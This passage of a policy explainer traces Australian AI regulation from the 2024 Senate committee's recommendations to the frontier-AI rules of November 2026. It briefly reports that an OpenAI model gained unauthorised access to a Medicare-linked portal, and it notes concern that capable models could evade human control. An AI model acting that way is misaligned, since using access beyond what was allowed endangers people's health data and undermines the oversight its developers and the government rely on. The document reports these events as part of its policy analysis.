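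They also pointed out that the electoral communications bill would have required a statement on any advertisement "substantially or entirely created or modified using digital technology" without defining digital technology or AI. They argued that the committee's own definition of AI was broad enough to include predictive text and image adjustments, so campaigns would put the statement on everything to be safe and voters would learn nothing from it. This is a good argument against Pocock's ban, which could make a leaflet unlawful because its author used predictive text. It is less convincing against voluntary codes, which carry no penalty. The guardrails, which the senators were willing to apply to elections, would also need a definition of AI.

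### Automated decisions

Automated decision-making includes software that has nothing to do with AI, such as a program that calculates a benefit from a formula. Robodebt, the best-known Australian failure of automated decision-making, did not use AI. *Automated decision-making* (Johnson and Harradine, 2024) explains that this government scheme unlawfully raised debts against welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019 by averaging their income. Suppose someone had no job for half the year and earned $26,000 in the other half. Averaging would suggest they earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they correctly reported no income and claimed benefits.

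Robodebt was not technically an AI system, as a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out, so rules limited to AI would not have stopped it. It also partly supports the committee's concern about payroll software, because its simple calculation did serious harm when the government applied it to many people.

The department had left government use of automated decisions to a separate framework. In Recommendation 12, the committee asks the government to carry out two proposals from the Royal Commission into Robodebt, for a consistent legal framework and a body to monitor automated decisions in government services. The committee adds that the framework should be "harmonious" with the guardrails. Otherwise, an agency that used AI to assess benefits could face two sets of rules on what to tell applicants. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*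 reports that the government had already accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The committee was therefore mainly pressing it to act.

Recommendation 11 also applies to private organisations. It would implement proposals from a review of the Privacy Act, including a right to request meaningful information about how an organisation made a "substantially automated" decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Under the guardrails, a person would be told that AI had played a part in a decision. This right would help them find out how it was made, which they need to know to challenge it.

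Witnesses disagreed about how fully AI decisions can be explained. *Automated decision-making*, another chapter of the final report by the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, reports Professor Anton van den Hengel's argument that a machine is easier to correct than a person because it will truthfully reveal its bias when asked. The ARC Centre of Excellence on Automated Decision-Making and Society replied that even the largest technology companies struggle to control bias credibly. Its view is more persuasive, since developers have to test for bias and can miss it. The Existential Risk Observatory wanted to keep generative AI out of government services because its decisions cannot be fully explained, but the committee did not recommend a ban.

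Several groups also wanted a regulator with a wider remit than the monitoring body in Recommendation 12. The Australian Human Rights Commission proposed a national AI Commissioner, and Digital Rights Watch wanted a regulator that could fine companies and order them to retrain their systems. The Actuaries Institute wanted existing regulators to issue guidance instead, which would be quicker. McGrath and Reynolds withheld their final position on Recommendations 11 and 12 until the Attorney-General's Department had finished consulting.

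### Copyright

The guardrails covered the source of training data but not payment for the people who created it. The government had referred copyright issues to a reference group that the Attorney-General announced in December 2023. In Recommendation 8, the committee asks the government to keep consulting creative workers through this group about the "unprecedented theft" of their work. Recommendation 9 goes further and would require developers of "AI products" to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data and to license and pay for them, whether or not their systems are high-risk.

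The technology companies gave the committee different answers about copyright. Google admitted that it trained on copyrighted works without permission or payment. It argued that leaving them out would deprive its models of information about modern events, since copyright lasts for at least 70 years after an author's death in most of the world. Amazon would not disclose its sources. Meta said that its datasets were too large for it to know which material was protected. When senators asked Google why it would not be more open about its training data, one of its executives mentioned the importance of protecting intellectual property, which the committee called hypocrisy, with some justification.

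Creative workers were worried about their incomes. In one survey, 94 per cent of responding members of the Australian Writers' Guild expected AI to harm their livelihoods, and in another, 82 per cent of music creators feared they might no longer make a living from their work. Some were also using AI themselves, including 22 per cent of members surveyed by the Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance.

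The law was less clear than the word "theft" implies. The Australian Copyright Council thought that training AI on copyrighted works without a licence might be an infringement and that the existing exceptions were unlikely to apply. The committee agreed that such training probably broke Australian law, but added that it should be unlawful if it was not already. A group representing schools and technical colleges disagreed, saying that Australia's strict rules held back AI development because American developers could rely on a broader "fair use" defence. The Copyright Agency replied that developers could license plenty of material, and that more than 24 American lawsuits were testing the limits of that defence.

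Disclosure is probably the most practical part of Recommendation 9, because authors cannot ask for payment if they do not know that a company has used their books. The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance asked only for public summaries of the training data, not a complete list of works, which might be impossible for a developer that has copied much of the public web. Recommendation 10 concerns payment for what a model produces, which is harder to arrange. Screen and writing guilds argued that AI can write a successful screenplay only because it has learned from successful screenplays by people. Even if that is true, someone would have to decide how much of a new script's income to pay to each of thousands of earlier writers, so the committee was sensible to ask only for urgent consultation.

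McGrath and Reynolds supported Recommendation 10 and called on developers to be open about their use of copyrighted works, but did not say whether the law should require them to be. Pocock asked for a bill to strengthen the Copyright Act and clarify how it applies to generative AI, along with money for a copyright register and enforcement.

### Catastrophic risk

In November 2023 Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The department's guardrails already included tests for dangerous capabilities. In the Parliament of Australia chapter on regulation, the committee also noted that the most capable models might help people exploit flaws in critical software or evade human control, and it called preventing catastrophic uses a "key consideration" for regulation.

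The committee also heard from Greg Sadler, chief executive of the Good Ancestors Project, who wanted an AI safety institute on the British model to focus on the risks of the next generation of models. The existing National AI Centre promotes AI adoption, a goal he said competed with safety. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* lists three tasks for the institute: evaluating advanced systems, driving research on their safety and working with similar bodies overseas. Other submitters, including the consulting firm Infosys and the campaign group Australia for AI Safety, supported an oversight body with functions such as evaluating models.

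The committee recommended no such institute and did not explain why. This may be because the Senate's terms of reference named bias, discrimination, error and threats to democracy, but not catastrophic risk. The committee may also have thought that a country with few developers of advanced models could rely on tests done elsewhere. But Recommendation 3 would place testing duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and someone in Australia would need the skill to judge whether their tests were adequate.

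Pocock took up the idea when he asked for a national AI safety centre. He quoted Sadler in support but did not suggest a budget or say what powers the centre should have. He also wrote that the centre was needed partly to keep Australia "at the forefront of AI research and development", which could give it the same divided purpose that Sadler had criticised in the National AI Centre.

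## What did the government do with the guardrails and the committee's report?

The government dropped its plan for economy-wide guardrails in 2025, and in April 2026 it responded to the committee without accepting or rejecting an AI Act. It changed direction again in November 2026, promising binding rules and a regulator, but only for companies that build the most advanced models. The promise came after an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to a portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

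### A new minister and the Productivity Commission's advice

The government had not introduced a guardrails bill by the May 2025 election, which Labor won. Ed Husic, who had launched the proposals paper, then lost his place in the ministry, and Tim Ayres became industry minister. Husic kept arguing publicly for an AI Act, according to Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. Alex Hawke, then the Coalition's industry spokesman, accused Labor of "dithering" and sending "mixed messages", although the Coalition had called such an Act a last resort.

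In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the guardrails. In the interim report of its inquiry *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it argued that many of the harms people fear from AI are familiar ones that the law already covers, whatever tool causes them. It said the government should therefore finish reviewing existing laws, fill any gaps with technology-neutral rules where possible, and make AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

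The commission was also concerned about investment. It thought AI could add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade, and that poorly designed regulation could hold back some of that gain. Neither this figure nor the forecast the Coalition senators had cited is much help in estimating what the guardrails would have cost.

The commission had a stronger case for reviewing existing law before adding guardrails. A guardrail that repeats a duty in consumer or safety law adds paperwork but no protection, and the government could identify such guardrails only by comparing them with existing law. But the department had already made part of that comparison in its 2024 proposals paper. The commission's final report, published in December 2025 after the government had made its own decision, still put existing law first.

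### Guidance and a national plan

The National AI Centre, part of the department, published the Guidance for AI Adoption in October 2025. The guidance replaced the voluntary standard and reduced its ten guardrails to six practices: decide who is accountable, understand the impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. One version is for organisations new to AI, and a longer one is for those with more complex systems or more experience.

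The shorter list is easier for a small firm to use, and the centre added editable policy templates. The government also offered a million free places on a short online course based on the guidance. But unlike the voluntary standard, the guidance was not meant to prepare companies for a future law. The supplier of a hiring tool could ignore all six practices, and only its customers and the general law would give it a reason to follow them.

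In November 2025 Ayres (2025) announced an AI Safety Institute to carry out technical assessments, work with similar bodies overseas and publish research. The National AI Plan, released on 2 December, had three goals: to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The third goal was based on existing law, and the plan did not adopt the mandatory guardrails or an AI Act. In the safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the Australian Government undertook to introduce "targeted laws where needed". Until then, according to a passage quoted in Canberra Daily's *National AI Plan must move fast to protect Australians*, the government would monitor AI and "respond to challenges as they arise".

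This went further than the Productivity Commission's advice. The commission had wanted to pause the guardrails while reviews looked for gaps, after which they might have returned. The plan set no date for reconsidering them. By August 2026, the law firm briefing *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) had described a single economy-wide framework for AI as "ruled-out".

### The reply to the committee

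The government tabled its response on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the final report, although the Senate expects a reply within three months. Such delays are common. The Queenslander's *Parliament reports still stacked in government in-tray* (2026) describes dozens of parliamentary reports that had waited months for an answer and others that had received only stock responses.

The Australian Government (2026) arranged its response in seven themes and listed under each the recommendations it "addresses". Recommendations 1 to 3, on an AI Act, the definition of high-risk AI, and general-purpose models, share a theme with workplace safety, election deepfakes and the Robodebt reforms. Under that theme, the government says established laws will "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. The terms "guardrails" and "AI Act" do not appear in the response, and a reader who had not seen the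 committee's report could not tell from the response that the committee had recommended an Act.

The government's response does not accept or reject any of the committee's 13 recommendations. The only recommendations it describes as accepted are two from the Robodebt royal commission, which the government had agreed to long before. The table shows what the government offered on each subject.

| Committee's recommendation | Government's answer in April 2026 |
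|---|---|
| 1–3: AI Act, definition of high risk, general-purpose models | No direct answer; existing law remains the foundation |
| 4: support for Australian AI capability | New research and business grants in 2026 and 2027 |
| 5: treat AI that affects workers' rights as high-risk | No direct answer; talks with employers and unions |
| 6: extend safety law to AI at work | A review of model safety laws is considering AI |
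| 7: consult on workplace regulation | Continued talks with employers and unions |
| 8–10: copyright and creative workers | No text and data mining exception; consultation on licensing and enforcement |
| 11: right to information about automated decisions | Under consideration |
| 12: framework and monitoring body for government decisions | Framework in development; no details of a monitoring body |
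| 13: coordinated AI infrastructure | Voluntary data-centre principles, developed with the states |

The AI Safety Institute is the main new body in the response. The government gave it $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. It will test frontier models, share what it learns with ministers and regulators, and join international research. This is close to what Pocock and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors had asked for, and it would give Australia some of the expertise needed to judge a developer's tests. However, the government says the institute "will not be a regulator". It can advise that a model is dangerous, but another body would have to act. Its budget is also small compared with the initial £100 million Britain gave the taskforce that became its own institute.

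The government said it was not considering a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy protected works for training without permission. It had first announced this in October 2025, after the Productivity Commission raised the idea. The decision leaves authors' existing copyright protection in place, but it does not require developers to disclose which books they used, as Recommendation 9 would. The government was still consulting on licensing, the status of material made with AI, and a cheaper way to bring small infringement claims.

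Recommendation 11's right to information about automated decisions would apply to private organisations as well as public ones. But the government said it was considering this right as part of its work on a framework for government services. Such a framework might help someone refused a benefit, but it would not obviously help a job applicant rejected by a retailer's software.

A narrower duty does apply to companies. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they substantially automate, and what kinds of personal information are used in those decisions. A job applicant might learn from the retailer's policy that software screens applications, but the duty does not entitle them to know how it scored theirs. The duty also relies on people reading privacy policies, a burden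 the committee had already pointed out. Parliament passed it in the same week that the committee reported, so the report did not prompt it.

The government's response on work relies on research by Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency, which found that 4 per cent of workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation. The agency expected the largest effects on employment to be at least a decade away. According to the response, this analysis was based on the capabilities of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. By April 2026 much more capable models were doing long software tasks with little supervision, so the estimate was a poor guide to how soon workers might need protection. In any case, most of the evidence behind Recommendations 5 to 7 concerned surveillance and rostering, which can harm people who keep their jobs.

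On elections, the government pointed to its 2024 electoral communications bill, which had lapsed when parliament dissolved for the 2025 election. It said it would consider any changes after another parliamentary committee finished reviewing the election. The government's election integrity taskforce judged that AI had not interfered with the running of the vote and was unlikely to have affected Australians' trust in the result. This finding gives some support to those who thought a rushed ban was unnecessary, though one election without serious problems is limited evidence about future ones.

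### The case for existing law and the case against it

The government regards AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and says the law already governs much of what people do with it. Its response lists privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, workplace safety and online safety law, among other laws. Each has a regulator that knows its field. When a new harm appears, parliament can amend the relevant law. In August 2024, for example, it clarified that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers AI-generated images. The government had also promised to restrict "nudify" apps and to legislate a digital duty of care, which would require technology companies to make their products safer for users.

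Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later made the economic argument in a speech quoted in Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. He said that trying to legislate for every possible risk "only creates the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether". Other countries' retreat from AI laws helped his case.

The best evidence against this position is the government's own interim response of January 2024, in which it found that existing laws probably do not do enough to prevent harm from AI before it occurs. In April 2026 it said Australia had "strong protections in place to address many risks". Both statements can be true, because a law may punish discrimination well and still do little to stop a biased product from reaching the market. But the April statement leaves the earlier concern unresolved, and the government did not explain why prevention had become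 less urgent. Some of the laws it listed are preventive, notably workplace safety law, but discrimination law mostly gives victims a claim after the harm has occurred.

The critics did not agree on a remedy. In September 2026 the Australian Greens (2026) called for an AI Act and a Minister for AI, and made David Shoebridge, the 2024 committee's deputy chair, their AI spokesperson. He said that scattered laws and responsibilities had produced "an incoherent and slow response". An Act would address the scattered laws more directly than a minister would, because appointing a minister would still leave existing regulators with different powers. The Australian Council of Trade Unions was more positive about the government's approach. Its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, told Canberra Daily that the AI Safety Institute would help hold technology companies accountable, though the institute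 cannot impose penalties.

### New standards in July 2026

On 15 July 2026 Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI in *AI in Australia's interests*, which they expected to legislate in early 2027. They also set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* treated the announcement as a major change of policy, and White & Case's *Australian AI Update* told businesses to expect enforceable AI-specific duties. ADM+S, the research centre on automated decision-making that had given evidence to the committee, published the opposing view that the government had again chosen softer standards over hard regulation such as the guardrails.

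The difference comes from what the standards covered. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. These requirements are mandatory, but they apply to the data centres themselves, so they would not prevent a biased hiring tool from running in one. The ministers also said that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. That would partly meet Recommendation 9, depending on how the law enforced it.

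Five days later the Australian Government published a list of AI safety priorities for consumers. Henry Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the renewed energy but said most of the priorities were old initiatives the government had put off for months or years. For example, the Robodebt royal commission had recommended the framework for automated government decisions in July 2023.

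### The joint committee and the Medicare portal

The Coalition, which had voted against setting up the 2024 committee, proposed a new one in 2026. Both houses established the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, with the government's support. Andrew Hastie, Jonno Duniam and Aaron Violi announced it for the Liberal Party of Australia. Its terms of reference covered 13 areas, including national security, productivity, data sovereignty, copyright and the adequacy of existing laws, according to Webb and colleagues. Public submissions were due by 14 September and the final report by 30 November. The joint committee therefore had a little over three months to cover a wider subject than the Senate committee had examined in eight months.

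In September OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to the Medicare-linked portal in June. The government ordered a rapid review, and the breach became central to the joint committee's work. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee in early October. He said staff could now stop a training run if the model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to, and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

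Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote in a newspaper article that the committee had been too gentle with Kwon. When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied harder questions himself, according to Brookes (2026) in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*.

On 12 October, before its final report, the committee sent Albanese a letter of early advice, which Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarises. The committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. That condition gives the government some leverage, but only over companies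 that want to train there. A model trained in the United States could still reach an Australian database through the internet. The government was accused of vetting the letter before it was sent, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

### Binding rules for frontier companies

On 10 November Albanese announced legislation to set safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties.

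The new plan brings back part of what the government had dropped. The 2024 guardrails also included testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting the system, and the committee's preferred option had an independent regulator. The new plan appears stricter on incidents. Under the guardrails, deployers would have reported problems to developers, whereas OpenAI would now have to tell the government promptly about a breach like the one in June.

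However, the new duties would cover much less than the Act the committee wanted. They would not apply to a small software company that sells a biased hiring tool, unless it also built frontier models. Which companies are covered would depend largely on how the legislation defines "frontier" companies, a problem the department had already faced when it consulted on computing thresholds in 2024.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. One was to consider mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour, where a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. Another concerned criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Agreeing to consider a measure commits the government to very little, but it did commit to incident reporting in the announcement on the same day.

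The joint committee's final report came out later in November with more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee supported an AI safety regulator and called for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. It also called for a mechanism to help creators get paid when developers train AI on their work, with penalties for companies that don't comply. It asked the government to encourage employers to consult staff before introducing AI. This is milder than the 2024 committee's proposal to bring AI under workplace safety law, where consultation is already a legal duty.

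Pocock, who had supported all of the Senate committee's recommendations in 2024, wrote a 69-page dissent this time. *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, The Guardian, quotes him as saying that Labor and the Coalition were putting foreign AI companies ahead of Australians. He agreed that creators should be paid but opposed any change to copyright law for now, because he feared that a new scheme would benefit technology companies more than enforcing the existing law would. He also wanted a 5 per cent levy on data-centre revenue and a halt to all new data-centre approvals until stricter rules were in place.
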